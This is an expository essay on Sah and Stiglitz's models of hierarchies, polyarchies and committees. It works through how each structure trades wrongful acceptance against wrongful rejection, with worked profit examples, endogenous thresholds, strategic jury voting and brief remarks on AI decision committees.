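# Hierarchies and Polyarchies: How Decision Structures Trade Wrongful Acceptance against Wrongful Rejection, and What This Implies for One AI or Many Principals

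## What are hierarchies and polyarchies, and what were the models built to explain?

A hierarchy and a polyarchy are two ways of combining the judgments of people who sometimes make mistakes. In a hierarchy, a proposal goes ahead only if everyone in a chain approves it. In a polyarchy, it goes ahead as soon as any one of several people or firms approves it. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz built mathematical models of both in the 1980s, mainly to compare bureaucratic economies with market economies. They found that, with equally skilled people in each, a hierarchy rejects more good proposals and a polyarchy accepts more bad ones.

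Suppose an engineer has designed a copying machine, and nobody yet knows whether it will sell. Two offices can judge the design, and each approves 80% of the designs that would make money and 20% of those that would lose it. If the offices are a lower and a higher bureau in one ministry, the lower bureau passes the designs it approves up to the higher one, and the factory starts work only if both approve. The ministry builds 64% of the money-making machines and 4% of the money-losing ones. If the offices are rival manufacturers, an engineer rejected by one can try the other. Between them, the rivals build 96% of the money-making machines, but also 36% of the money-losing ones.

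The offices are equally skilled in both cases. Only the arrangement differs.

### The terms

The copier is a *project*, which is anything that someone may accept or reject, such as an investment, a policy, an action or, in Sah's *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (1991), an idea that an organisation might pursue. A project is good if its true value, counting all benefits and costs, is positive, and bad if it is negative. Each office is a *decider*, meaning a person, office, firm or AI that judges a project and accepts or rejects it with some chance of error. Sah and Stiglitz, in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985), call a decider a "screen" and compare it to a black box that flashes a light when it rates a project as good. The *portfolio* is the mix of good and bad projects that come up for decision, with their gains and losses.

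An *architecture* is the rule and order by which several deciders' judgments become one outcome. Sah and Stiglitz took the word from computers and electrical systems, and they include in it who gathers which information and who passes what to whom. Their hierarchy has two bureaus, and every project goes first to the lower one, which discards some and forwards the rest to the higher one. Their polyarchy has two firms. Each project arrives at one of them at random and moves to the other if the first turns it down. A firm never judges the same project twice and can't tell whether its rival has already turned a project down. A *committee* is a third architecture, in which n deciders all judge a project and it goes ahead if at least k approve.

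Deciders can make two kinds of error. A *wrongful rejection*, or error of omission, is turning down a good project, and a *wrongful acceptance*, or error of commission, is letting a bad one go ahead. Sah and Stiglitz use the statistical labels, calling a wrongful rejection a "Type I" error and a wrongful acceptance a "Type II" error. These labels depend on the tester's starting presumption, because a Type I error is the rejection of a presumption that is true. Sah and Stiglitz's usage fits a presumption that projects are good. Other papers on organisations presume that projects are bad, which swaps the labels, so the plain names are safer.

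Sah gives two examples of wrongful rejection. When the technology behind the photocopier became feasible, almost all the major office-equipment companies failed to see an attractive market for it; Xerox was the exception. Two economics journals rejected Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's 1973 paper on pricing derivatives, which became a landmark of financial economics, before one of them accepted it. These examples don't show how common such mistakes are, and we know about them only because someone eventually accepted the idea. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984), an earlier version of the 1985 paper, Sah and Stiglitz noted how hard it is to learn the profit from a project nobody undertook. A wrongful acceptance, by contrast, usually produces measurable losses.

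### Relays in series and in parallel

Sah and Stiglitz compare hierarchies to relays wired in series and polyarchies to relays wired in parallel. A relay is a switch that an electrical signal opens or closes. Current flows through two relays in series only when both close, and through two relays in parallel when either one closes. A faulty relay can stay open when it should close, which corresponds to wrongful rejection, or close when it should stay open, which corresponds to wrongful acceptance. A series circuit guards against one relay closing by mistake, but it is interrupted more often. A parallel circuit keeps the current flowing when one relay sticks open, but a single relay closing by mistake is enough to switch it on.

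Engineers studied such circuits well before economists did. The Moore–Shannon theorem shows that enough relays, arranged in suitable patterns, can form a network as reliable as one likes, provided each relay works better than chance. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, point out that this result depends much more on the unlimited supply of relays than on the particular pattern. Deciders cost money, so an organisation stops adding them long before its decisions are perfect. Sah adds that people, unlike relays, garble what they pass on to one another, so decisions would still contain errors even if labour were free.

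The comparison with relays also leaves out how much evaluation each structure requires. A hierarchy of five approves exactly the projects that a committee of five would approve under a unanimity rule, but all five committee members study every project, while the upper levels of the hierarchy see only what the lower levels have sent up. Sah and Stiglitz therefore treat committees, hierarchies and polyarchies separately.

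Whether a group is a hierarchy or a polyarchy depends on who can approve a project, not on rank. Sah and Stiglitz show this by replacing approvals with vetoes. If projects proceed by default and any one unit can stop them, a group of independent units behaves like a hierarchy, because a project proceeds only if every unit lets it pass.

### Markets and bureaucracies

The models were built to address an old question in economics, whether it matters if a market or a bureaucracy runs an economy. Oskar Lange, Abba Lerner and Fred Taylor had argued that it need not. Their theorem holds that a socialist economy that uses prices to guide its managers behaves essentially like a competitive capitalist one. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, a short 1985 paper, Sah and Stiglitz objected that the theorem rests on models that leave out the most important differences between the two systems.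 Managers in those models make no real decisions, because they can look up the right production technique in a book of blueprints at no cost and without ever making a mistake.

Markets and bureaucracies produce different results when managers can make mistakes. If a single bureau rejects a profitable idea for a new product, the idea goes unused. If one firm in a market rejects it, another may take it up, just as another may take up a bad idea that the first rejected. Sah and Stiglitz saw this difference as a way to sort out a debate in which each side was partly right. Supporters of markets said that markets give a good idea many chances. Their critics replied that nobody checks the incompetent and that rival firms waste effort evaluating the same project twice. Critics of bureaucracy complained that checking is costly and rejects good projects along with bad ones. With perfect judgment,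 the two sides would have nothing to debate, because either system would accept every good project and reject every bad one.

Sah and Stiglitz acknowledge that a polyarchy only loosely matches a market. A large firm is a chain of approvals, so a market economy is closer to a polyarchy of hierarchies. They also expected the models to apply inside corporations, where a board might choose its decision structure more deliberately than a society does.

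### The papers from 1984 to 1991

Sah and Stiglitz's working paper of April 1984 already compared the profits of hierarchies and polyarchies. They also asked how an architecture affects the projects that inventors bring forward, since few people will develop ideas that a system almost always refuses. In the abstract, they judged that the conditions under which polyarchies perform better "appear to be more plausible". The abstract of the published article, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986, *American Economic Review*), omits that judgment. The 1985 revision also mentioned inventors only briefly, in a list of possible extensions. In that revision, Sah and Stiglitz declined to look for a best economic system, partly because they doubted that societies choose their systems well. They reasoned that people who make mistakes about investments will also make mistakes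 about how to organise a society.

The later papers extended the analysis from projects to people and rules. In July 1986 Sah and Stiglitz, in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, examined who appoints the next generation of managers. They found that the quality of managers varies more over time in a more centralised system. One person there appoints many managers, so a highly capable one does a great deal of good and an inept one does matching harm. The 1988 paper examined how large committees should be and how many approvals they should require.

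Sah's 1991 survey extended the argument to political authority. He compared a society to a fortune that its owner divides among investment managers of uncertain ability. With few managers, the average return is the same as with many, but it varies more. Sah offered this as one effect among several and allowed that coordination might favour centralised societies. He also conjectured, but left open, that deciders reject very good unfamiliar projects too often because such projects are hard for even two experts to discuss. If so, long chains of approval would hold back innovation.

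### What the models assume and what they leave out

The models of hierarchies, polyarchies and committees assume, among other simplifications, that the deciders share the same aims and differ only in judgment. Sah and Stiglitz use this assumption to distinguish their work from the theory of voting, which deals with people who want different things. The models therefore do not cover value errors, which are mistakes about what counts as good and would recur in every decision they affect.

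Another assumption is that the deciders err independently. The 1985 text mentions this in one sentence at the end of a footnote, but the figures for the copier depend on it. If the higher bureau always made the same mistakes as the lower one, the ministry would approve 80 in a hundred of the good designs and 20 in a hundred of the bad ones, as a single office would. The same would be true of the two rival firms if their mistakes always matched. Error correlation, the usual measure of the degree to which deciders err on the same projects, runs from 0 for independent deciders to 1 for copies of a single decider.

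Deciders also send each other only a yes or a no. The higher bureau learns that the lower one approved the copier, but not why. Sah and Stiglitz concede that in their simplest model, where each decider sees a single number, the decider could report that number. They keep the restriction because real evaluators weigh many facts against experience that they cannot fully put into words. Without a limit like this, the two bureaus could pool all they know and decide as one well-informed person, and the order of approvals would hardly matter.

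The models also assume that all deciders are equally able, though the work on managers and on political authority drops this assumption. Each decider is more likely to approve a good project than a bad one. The value of one project is assumed not to depend on whether another goes ahead, and there is no limit on how many can. In the basic version, each decider's chances of error are fixed, whatever the architecture. Sah and Stiglitz relaxed this by letting deciders choose an acceptance threshold, which is how good a project must look before they approve it.

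Sah and Stiglitz also set aside three familiar arguments for decentralisation. They did not discuss whether free markets support political freedom. They left out the claim that markets efficiently solve a one-off allocation problem, in which firms and households settle once and for all who produces and receives what. They also left out incentives, such as rewarding rival firms by comparing their results, because other economists had already written a great deal about them. They insisted that organisations can perform badly through honest error as well as bad intentions, but their models offer little help to a reader who cares most about corruption or idleness. A calculation that favours one architecture could also change once incentives are included.

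A more basic objection is that the comparison is pointless because a hierarchy can always choose to decentralise, so it can never do worse than a polyarchy. Sah and Stiglitz answer that whoever has the right to intervene is also obliged to do so when circumstances call for it, and must keep gathering information to know when. Only a firm commitment not to intervene would make the hierarchy equivalent to a polyarchy. They left the full analysis of this point for another occasion.

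Sah and Stiglitz set political freedom aside, so their "polyarchy" has little to do with the better-known use of the word in political science. According to the encyclopedia entry *Polyarchy*, the word entered English in the seventeenth century, meaning "government by many", and then fell out of use. The political scientists Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom revived it in 1953 for a process by which non-leaders control leaders. By 1971 Dahl was using it for a type of regime that includes most people and leaves wide room for public opposition. Dahl's term covers a country with free elections even if every public project there needs six signatures, while Sah and Stiglitz's would cover two rival firms under a dictator.

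Their vocabulary can also describe a sovereign AI, which acts on its own values and which nobody can overrule, and a world of many principals. Each principal is a person, group or state that decides for itself, with or without an AI acting for it. The sovereign AI differs from a hierarchy because a single decider has no chain of approvals above it, and the many principals may differ from a polyarchy because they may not share the same aims.

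## Which structure makes which mistakes, and when does each do better?

The copier figures follow from a rule that holds for any chance of error. Let p be the probability that one decider approves a given project, and suppose that every decider in both structures has the same p. A hierarchy of two requires both approvals, so the project goes ahead with probability p². In a polyarchy of two, the first firm approves it with probability p, and a rejection followed by the rival's approval has probability (1 − p)p. The total is p + (1 − p)p, which equals 2p − p². The difference between the structures is

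(2p − p²) − p² = 2p(1 − p).

This gap is positive whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1, so a polyarchy is more likely than a hierarchy to accept any project on which a decider might go either way. It therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones, wherever we draw the line between good and bad. The gap is widest at p = 0.5, where a polyarchy accepts three-quarters of such projects and a hierarchy accepts a quarter, and it shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

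Sah and Stiglitz explain the result by removing the second unit from each structure, which leaves one decider who accepts a share p of projects. Restoring the rival firm can only add accepted projects, while restoring the higher bureau can only remove them. The two changes are equally large, so a single decider's acceptance rate is always exactly midway between those of the two structures.

When he restates the result, Stiglitz (1989), in *Incentives, Information, and Organizational Design*, limits it to structures whose deciders are equally strict.

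### A worked example

Suppose each decider approves 70% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, and half the projects are good. The table gives the average profit per project considered, counting the gain from one good project as 1. A rejected project earns nothing.

| | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted | Share of accepted projects that are good | Profit if a bad project loses 1 | Profit if a bad project loses 10 |
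|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy of two | 49% | 4% | 92% | 0.225 | 0.045 |
| Single decider | 70% | 20% | 78% | 0.25 | −0.65 |
| Polyarchy of two | 91% | 36% | 72% | 0.275 | −1.345 |

When a bad project loses as much as a good one gains, the polyarchy earns the most. It accepts nine times as many bad projects as the hierarchy, but it also accepts many good projects that the hierarchy rejects. When a bad project loses ten times what a good one gains, only the hierarchy makes a profit.

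The share of accepted projects that turn out well is a poor guide to which structure earns more. That share is 92% for the hierarchy and 72% for the polyarchy, whatever the stakes. At equal stakes the polyarchy still earns more, because the hierarchy gets its higher share partly by rejecting profitable projects.

### Projects on which the deciders disagree

Suppose both deciders review every project. Out of 100 good projects, both approve 49, they disagree about 42, and both reject 9. Out of 100 bad ones, both approve 4, they disagree about 32, and both reject 64. The hierarchy and the polyarchy each accept projects with two approvals and reject those with none. They differ only on projects with split reviews, which the polyarchy accepts and the hierarchy rejects. Sah and Stiglitz conclude that the polyarchy does better exactly when a project with a split review is worth accepting on average.

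In the example, the projects with split reviews bring 42 gains and 32 losses. If each gain and loss is the same size, the surplus is 10 over 200 projects, or 0.05 per project. This is the difference between the polyarchy's 0.275 and the hierarchy's 0.225. If each loss is ten times as large, the same projects gain 42 and lose 320.

To state the condition in general, let a be the share of good projects in the portfolio, z₁ the gain from a good project and z₂ the loss from a bad one. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that a decider approves a good and a bad project. Two deciders disagree about a good project with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁) and about a bad one with probability 2p₂(1 − p₂). The 2s cancel, and the polyarchy earns more than the hierarchy if

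a·z₁·p₁(1 − p₁) > (1 − a)·z₂·p₂(1 − p₂).

It helps to separate the facts about the portfolio from the facts about the deciders. In their 1988 article, Sah and Stiglitz sum up the portfolio in one number, β = (1 − a)z₂ / (a·z₁), which is the expected loss from bad projects divided by the expected gain from good ones. If β is 1, accepting projects at random would break even. A higher β means a worse portfolio. The condition then becomes

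β < (p₁/p₂) × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂)).

The right-hand side compares the evidence in an approval with the evidence in a rejection. In the example, a decider is 3.5 times as likely to approve a good project as a bad one, and 0.375 times as likely to reject it. Multiplying these gives about 1.31, so a project with one approval and one rejection is slightly more likely to be good than it was before review. The polyarchy does better when expected losses are less than about 1.31 times expected gains.

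*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses the same ratio, which it calls κ, to choose approval rules for groups of AI models. It recommends strict rules for deployment gates and safety reviews, where wrongful acceptances do a lot of damage, and loose rules for sorting through new ideas. This advice is sound when the ratio is far from 1, but near 1 the best rule also depends on which errors the deciders tend to make.

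Neither structure is worth using if the portfolio is extreme enough. With the deciders in the example, accepting everything without review earns more than the polyarchy if β is below about 0.14, and even the hierarchy loses money if β is above 12.25. The polyarchy is the best choice between 0.14 and 1.31, and the hierarchy is the best between 1.31 and 12.25. A single decider is never the best choice, because its profit is always the average of the hierarchy's and the polyarchy's.

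The comparison changes if each review costs money. Sah and Stiglitz leave this cost out by assuming that it depends only on the number of deciders, which is two in both structures. In the example, the second firm has to review the 55% of projects that the first rejected, and the higher bureau has to review the 45% that the lower one passed. At equal stakes, a single decider does better than either structure once a review costs more than about 4.5% of the gain from a good project.

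Adding deciders to either structure soon stops helping. A polyarchy of three accepts 97% of the good projects in the example but also 49% of the bad ones. At equal stakes it earns 0.2425 per project, less than a single decider does. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a note on how well the two forms perform as their size changes, similarly concludes that an organisation using either of them is usually not using the best structure available.

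### The diagram of regions

Sah and Stiglitz draw the comparison as a square in which each point is a possible kind of decider. The horizontal axis is p₁, the chance of approving a good project, and the vertical axis is p₂, the chance of approving a bad one. A perfect decider would be at the bottom right corner, approving every good project and no bad ones. Deciders on the diagonal from bottom left to top right approve good and bad projects equally often, so they cannot tell the two apart. Only the triangle below the diagonal matters, because deciders there approve good projects more often than bad ones.

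If β is 1, the line p₁ + p₂ = 1, which runs from the bottom right corner to the centre of the square, cuts this triangle in half. The polyarchy earns more below and to the left of the line, where the sum is less than 1, and the hierarchy earns more on the other side. When the sum is less than 1, a decider is more likely to reject a good project (1 − p₁) than to accept a bad one (p₂), so the polyarchy's second chance for rejected projects is worth more than the hierarchy's second check on accepted ones.

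The decider in the example has a sum of 0.9, just below the dividing line of 1, so the polyarchy earns more. Suppose the deciders become a little more lenient and approve 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. A single decider still earns 0.25 at equal stakes, but the hierarchy now earns 0.275 and the polyarchy 0.225. The copier offices, at 80% and 20%, are exactly on the line. If good and bad designs were equally common and had equally large effects, the ministry and the rival manufacturers would earn the same.

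In these comparisons, the ranking of the two structures reverses even though the costs of the two errors stay fixed. Relative costs are therefore only part of what determines the best structure, although *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a paper on combining human and machine decisions, summarises Sah and Stiglitz's work by saying that the best structure depends on them. The paper also points out that a designer can specify how a machine should err, which amounts to choosing its place in the square. Making a machine more lenient or more strict could therefore make the other structure the better one.

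When the portfolio is worse than break-even, the dividing line becomes a hyperbola. It forms an arch that rises from the bottom left corner, peaks below the centre of the square and comes down at the bottom right corner. The polyarchy does better only under the arch, which flattens toward the bottom edge as the portfolio gets worse. At β = 10 the peak is at 2.6%, so a polyarchy can do better only if its deciders approve fewer than 2.6% of bad projects, whatever share of good ones they approve. When the portfolio is better than break-even, the curve joins the two right-hand corners and bulges to the left, and the hierarchy does better only between the curve and the right edge.

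A polyarchy does better across a wider range of portfolios when its deciders are strict. If each approves only 30% of good projects but just 5% of bad ones, the polyarchy does better than a hierarchy until expected losses reach 4.4 times expected gains. Approval from such a strict decider is strong evidence for a project, but rejection is weak evidence against it, because these deciders reject most good projects too.

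### Better and worse portfolios

If error rates stay fixed, the polyarchy does better relative to the hierarchy when a larger share of projects is good, when good projects gain more, or when bad projects lose less. In the example, if a good project gains as much as a bad one loses, the hierarchy does better when fewer than 43% of projects are good. If only 20% are good, the hierarchy earns 0.066 per project and the polyarchy loses 0.106.

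Sah and Stiglitz caution in a footnote that this result assumes only one thing changes at a time. Deciders who saw mostly bad projects would probably become stricter, which might improve the polyarchy's relative performance.

The structure may also affect which projects inventors develop. In their 1984 working paper, Sah and Stiglitz suppose that inventors can develop more good projects only by developing fewer bad ones. Inventors receive a fixed fee for every project and a bonus if it goes ahead. In the example, a good project is 12 times as likely as a bad one to get through the hierarchy, but only 2.5 times as likely to get through the polyarchy. Inventors who earn mainly from bonuses therefore have more reason to work on good projects if a hierarchy will do the judging.

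This reverses if p₁ + p₂ is below 1 and the fixed fee is large enough, which in the example means more than 1.4 times the bonus. Inventors are then sure of most of their income, and the comparison depends on how many percentage points a good project adds to the chance of acceptance, which is 55 in the polyarchy and 45 in the hierarchy. This calculation leaves out another disadvantage of the hierarchy. It accepts fewer projects of every kind, so, as Sah and Stiglitz note in the 1985 version, it would have to pay more for each accepted project to get the same effort from inventors.

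### Projects of many different values

Real projects do not come in two sizes. Let x be a project's true value and p(x) the chance that a decider approves a project of that value. The polyarchy's extra profit per project is then the average, over the whole portfolio, of

2x·p(x)(1 − p(x)).

Each project's value counts toward the comparison in proportion to the chance that two deciders would disagree about it. A very bad project that almost every decider rejects therefore has little effect for its size, as does a very good project that almost every decider approves.

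For this reason, a portfolio can get worse in a way that helps the polyarchy relative to the hierarchy. Take a project that loses 1 and that each decider approves 20% of the time. On average, the polyarchy loses 0.32 more on it than the hierarchy does. Replace it with a project that loses 2 but looks so bad that each decider approves it only 5% of the time, and the extra loss falls to 0.19. Sah and Stiglitz find that the effect of a better or worse portfolio is ambiguous in general, but the simple rule from the two-kind case holds if all projects are worth close to zero.

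To get more definite results, they assume that the chance of approval rises with a project's value in a straight line. Let m be the average value of the projects, q the chance that a decider approves a project of average value, s the slope of the line and V the variance of project values. Let T be the average cubed distance from the mean, which is positive if the portfolio has a long tail of large gains and negative if it has a long tail of large losses. The polyarchy's extra profit per project is

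2[m(q(1 − q) − s²V) + s(1 − 2q)V − s²T].

The expression that multiplies m is always positive because chances of approval are between 0 and 1, so a higher average value favours the polyarchy. The middle term is positive if deciders are strict, meaning that they approve the average project less than half the time, and it grows with the spread of values. If the portfolio is symmetric and its average value is zero, only this term is left, and the polyarchy does better with strict deciders and worse with lenient ones. If deciders can't tell projects apart at all, s is zero and only the term in m is left, so a polyarchy can't do better unless the average project makes money.

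The last term means that, with the other quantities fixed, a long tail of large losses favours the polyarchy, even though it has the weaker safeguards. When the chance of approval rises in a straight line with a project's value, the worst projects are the easiest to recognise. Deciders hardly ever approve them, so they rarely cause a split review. For the average to stay the same despite a few terrible projects, most of the others must be somewhat better than average, and these are the projects deciders disagree about.

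### Are the conditions that favour polyarchy the more plausible ones?

The 1984 abstract claimed that they are. In the body of that paper, Sah and Stiglitz appeal to common experience, in which unprofitable ideas are plentiful, profitable ones are scarce, even the best project makes a limited profit, and the worst can lose far more than the best can gain. They offer no data for this, and with fixed error rates these observations don't all favor the same structure.

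A scarcity of good ideas favors the hierarchy, because it lowers a in the two-kind model and m in the straight-line model. The polyarchy can still do better if project values vary widely enough and deciders are strict. Suppose the average project loses 0.5, a decider approves it 30% of the time, and each extra unit of value raises the chance of approval by 20 percentage points. If project values are distributed symmetrically around the average, the polyarchy earns more once their standard deviation exceeds about 1, or twice the average loss. That is not an extreme requirement, so the claim has some support in this setting.

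The argument from large losses is weaker, because it depends on deciders recognising the worst projects. Some dangerous projects, such as a drug with a rare and serious side effect that early trials were too small to detect, look much like sound ones. In the two-kind example, the polyarchy loses 1.345 per project when a bad project loses ten times what a good one gains and each decider approves 20% of the bad ones. At those stakes, the polyarchy does better than the hierarchy only if each decider approves no more than about 2% of the bad projects. If the worst projects are hard to spot, large losses therefore favour the hierarchy instead.

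The assumption that gains are limited also fails in some fields. *Organizational Selection of Innovation* (2024) mentions attempts to reduce wrongful rejections where success follows a power law, meaning that a few projects bring in most of the returns. In the straight-line model, a tail of large gains would favour the hierarchy, since the biggest winners would be the easiest to approve. But office-equipment companies passed over the photocopier, which suggests that this is not always so. If deciders approve the biggest winners no more often than ordinary good projects, a second chance at approval becomes very valuable. With the error rates in the example, a gain of 10 from each good project and a loss of 1 from each bad one, the polyarchy earns 4.37 per project and the hierarchy 2.43.

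The 1984 claim is too strong as a general statement about deciders with fixed error rates. It is reasonable where deciders are strict, project values vary widely and the worst projects are easy to recognise, but it fails where a project can do great harm without looking dangerous. Sah and Stiglitz also supported the claim with a separate calculation in which deciders chose their own acceptance thresholds instead of having fixed error rates. In that calculation, a shortage of good projects favoured the polyarchy.

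## Does the comparison hold once deciders know their place in the structure?

In the fixed-error model, an office approves 20% of bad projects whether its approval is final or someone else will check it. A real decider would probably adjust to its position. In the second half of *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz let each decider choose its acceptance threshold. They found that deciders in a polyarchy become stricter than those in a hierarchy, so the fixed-error model's ranking of the two structures' errors may not hold.

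### Why firms are stricter than bureaus

In this version, each decider sees a project's true value plus random noise that averages zero. It approves the project if the value it sees is above its threshold. A higher threshold blocks more bad projects and more good ones. The two bureaus use the thresholds that maximise the hierarchy's total profit. Each firm maximises its own profit, taking its rival's threshold as given.

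Firms choose from a worse pool of designs than bureaus do. The copier offices approve 80% of good designs and 20% of bad ones. If half of all designs are good, only 40% of those that reach a firm are good. This is because a firm sees half of the designs first, but also sees those its rival saw first and rejected, which are mostly bad. The higher bureau sees only designs that the lower bureau has approved, 80% of which are good. The lower bureau sees every design, but its approval matters only for those the higher bureau would also approve, and 80% of those are good too.

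A borderline design is therefore more likely to be good if it reaches a bureau than if it reaches a firm, so bureaus can set lower thresholds. A single decider would judge the original pool, in which half the designs are good, and would set a threshold between the bureau's and the firm's.

The formulas show the same effect. Let p(x) be the chance that one decider approves a project of value x, and q(x) the chance that the other does. A firm's expected profit per project is the average of ½·x·p(x)(2 − q(x)), and the hierarchy's is the average of x·p(x)q(x). Since q is higher for better projects, the firm's formula gives extra weight to bad projects and the hierarchy's to good ones. Sah and Stiglitz prove that firms are stricter than bureaus when the best thresholds are not at either extreme and both bureaus use the same one.

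They saw a sign of this in firms that insist on an expected return above 20% before investing, although their returns average much less. Other explanations also fit. *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (2023) cites a 1995 finding by Poterba and Summers that US firms require returns well above their cost of capital. It suggests that such firms may be responding to employees who know more about the available projects and can hide some of them. Incentives can also lower thresholds. In *A Double Moral Hazard Model*, divisional firms have looser standards and adopt more projects than functional ones, partly because a firm's structure also affects how well people carry out the projects they select.

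### A case where the errors switch places

Suppose a good project gains 1, a bad one loses 1, and the noise is equally likely to take any value between −2 and 2. A good project can then appear to be worth anywhere from −1 to 3, and a bad one anywhere from −3 to 1. A decider with a threshold of 1 rejects every bad project but also half the good ones, while a decider with a threshold of −1 approves every good project but also half the bad ones. No decider gains by setting a threshold outside the range from −1 to 1. The table applies the formulas that Sah and Stiglitz derived for this kind of noise and gives profit per project considered.

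| Share of projects that are good | Hierarchy accepts | Hierarchy's profit | Polyarchy accepts | Polyarchy's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% of good, 0% of bad | 0.15 | 75% of good, 0% of bad | 0.225 |
| 50% | 100% of good, 25% of bad | 0.375 | 75% of good, 0% of bad | 0.375 |
| 70% | 100% of good, 25% of bad | 0.625 | 100% of good, 75% of bad | 0.475 |

When half the projects are good, the two structures earn the same, but each makes the other's usual mistake. The hierarchy accepts some bad projects and rejects no good ones, because both bureaus are lenient, relying on each other to catch bad projects. The polyarchy rejects some good projects and accepts no bad ones, because both firms are strict, having nobody to rely on. In this example, the usual errors are reversed whenever between 33% and 57% of projects are good.

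When only 30% of projects are good, the hierarchy does best by blocking every bad one. One strict bureau can do this alone, so the other bureau adds nothing. In the polyarchy, both firms are strict, and each gives a second chance to good projects that the other rejected.

When 70% of projects are good, all four deciders are lenient and every good project goes ahead. The second bureau still removes some bad projects, while the second firm only gives them another chance to be accepted.

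Sah and Stiglitz show that, with evenly spread noise and equal gains and losses, the polyarchy earns more whenever fewer than half the projects are good. This reverses the fixed-error result, where a worse portfolio favoured the hierarchy because deciders kept approving the same share of bad projects and the polyarchy accepted most of these mistakes. Deciders who can adjust their standards become strict enough to block the bad projects, which removes the polyarchy's main weakness.

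This result depends on the shape of the noise. With evenly spread noise, a high enough threshold blocks every bad project. If the noise follows a bell curve, a bad project occasionally looks excellent, so no threshold blocks every bad project. Suppose the bell curve's standard deviation equals the gain from a good project, and each decider sets the best threshold for its position. The hierarchy then earns more per project than the polyarchy: 0.204 versus 0.190 if 30% of projects are good, and 0.598 versus 0.578 if 70% are good. The polyarchy again accepts more good projects and more bad ones.

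The evenly spread case is therefore weak support for the claim that polyarchies do better under plausible conditions. Gehrig, Regibeau and Rockett also disagreed with Sah and Stiglitz in *Project evaluation and organizational form* (2000), which studies deciders who choose their own thresholds for cost-cutting research projects. They found that the better structure depends on the curvature of the screening function, which is how the chance of approval bends as a project's value rises. Looking back in 1991, Sah mentioned a different condition. In the particular cases he and Stiglitz had analysed, the polyarchy earned more when the deciders' observations were very noisy.

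### What rival firms ignore

A hierarchy sets its thresholds to maximise its total profit, but nobody in a polyarchy maximises the two firms' combined profit. Each firm ignores how its decisions affect the other, an effect economists call an externality.

One externality comes from each firm's threshold for accepting projects. Sah and Stiglitz point out that the more projects a firm rejects, the poorer the mix its rival has to judge. Their formulas nonetheless imply that firms, though stricter than bureaus, are too lenient to maximise their combined profit. If a firm accepts a borderline project, the project goes ahead on one doubtful judgment. If the firm rejects it, the project goes ahead only if the rival accepts it. The second outcome is better for the polyarchy as a whole, but the rejecting firm earns nothing from it.

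In the example with 70% good projects, the polyarchy earns 0.475 per project, less than the 0.55 a single decider would earn. If one firm raised its threshold to 1, the polyarchy would also earn 0.55. Neither firm would choose to do this, because its profit would fall from about 0.24 to 0.175 while its rival's would rise.

The other externality arises when deciders can pay for more accurate evaluations. Some of the good projects a firm gains by judging more accurately are ones its rival would have undertaken anyway, and each project it rejects costs the rival money to evaluate. Firms ignore both effects, so they overestimate the return on careful evaluation.

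A hierarchy instead has to decide where to spend on evaluation. A careful lower bureau sends up better projects, but care is expensive there because that bureau evaluates every project. A careless one rejects good projects that nobody will look at again. Sah and Stiglitz could not say in general which structure would spend more.

Some of these problems can be fixed. A corporation whose divisions compete could set their thresholds centrally. Firms could also label the projects they reject, so that a rival could be stricter with them than with new ones, although labelling has a cost. Labels would be useless in a hierarchy, because nobody there re-examines a rejected project.

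The problem changes again if only a fixed number of projects can be undertaken, as when a country has a limited number of dam sites. A polyarchy must then use stricter thresholds than a hierarchy to avoid accepting too many. Since both undertake the same number, the better structure is the one that picks more good projects. *Dynamic screening* (2022) finds that the number of places also affects whether a second stage of screening helps. Under certain conditions on how the two stages divide the rejections, a single stage selects better when very few candidates can be accepted, and two stages select better when only the worst few must be rejected.

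### Jurors who vote against their own evidence

A jury that must be unanimous to convict works like a hierarchy, with a guilty verdict in place of an approval. Requiring more jurors to agree should protect the innocent, just as adding bureaus should block bad projects. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed in *Convicting the Innocent* that this protection can fail if jurors think about when their votes matter.

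Under unanimity, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if every other juror votes guilty. A juror who doubts the defendant's guilt may reason that, if everyone else is voting guilty, the evidence against the defendant must be strong, and so vote guilty too. This is called strategic voting, as opposed to sincere voting, in which jurors vote according to their own evidence.

Suppose each juror's private evidence points to the correct verdict 80% of the time, half of defendants are guilty, and jurors consider both kinds of error equally bad. If 12 jurors vote sincerely, they almost never convict an innocent person, but they acquit 93% of the guilty. If they vote strategically, they acquit only 37% of the guilty but convict 14% of the innocent, compared with 8% for a strategic jury of three. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* uses "Jury Paradox" for the finding that the chance of convicting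 an innocent person never falls to zero, however large the jury.

In this example, strategic voting produces fewer wrong verdicts in total than sincere voting under the same rule, so it isn't a mistake by the jurors. But unanimity no longer gives the protection that people expect from it. The jurors reason as the lower bureau does when it relaxes its threshold. In this model, however, each juror's evidence points one way or the other, so relaxing means sometimes ignoring the evidence altogether.

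The result also depends on jurors not being able to share what they know. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds mistrials and communication between jurors to the model. It identifies conditions under which sincere voting is a stable outcome, and finds that juries then make fewer errors under unanimity than under any other voting rule. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) reports that many people did vote strategically under unanimity in the laboratory, but that the theory predicted individual votes better than group verdicts.

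### Which projects people propose

Adjusting thresholds changes which of the proposed projects are accepted. The structure can also change which projects are proposed, because few people develop unfamiliar ideas that have almost no chance of acceptance. Sah attributes this partly to money, but also to inventors' wish to see their ideas used. A count of wrongful rejections doesn't include these undeveloped ideas, because nobody proposed them.

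Sah thought this might be a particular danger in large organisations that divide evaluation among specialists. Technical, marketing and financial groups may each judge a new idea by their own criteria. If each can veto it, very few unusual ideas will be accepted, even if this division of labour works well for routine production.

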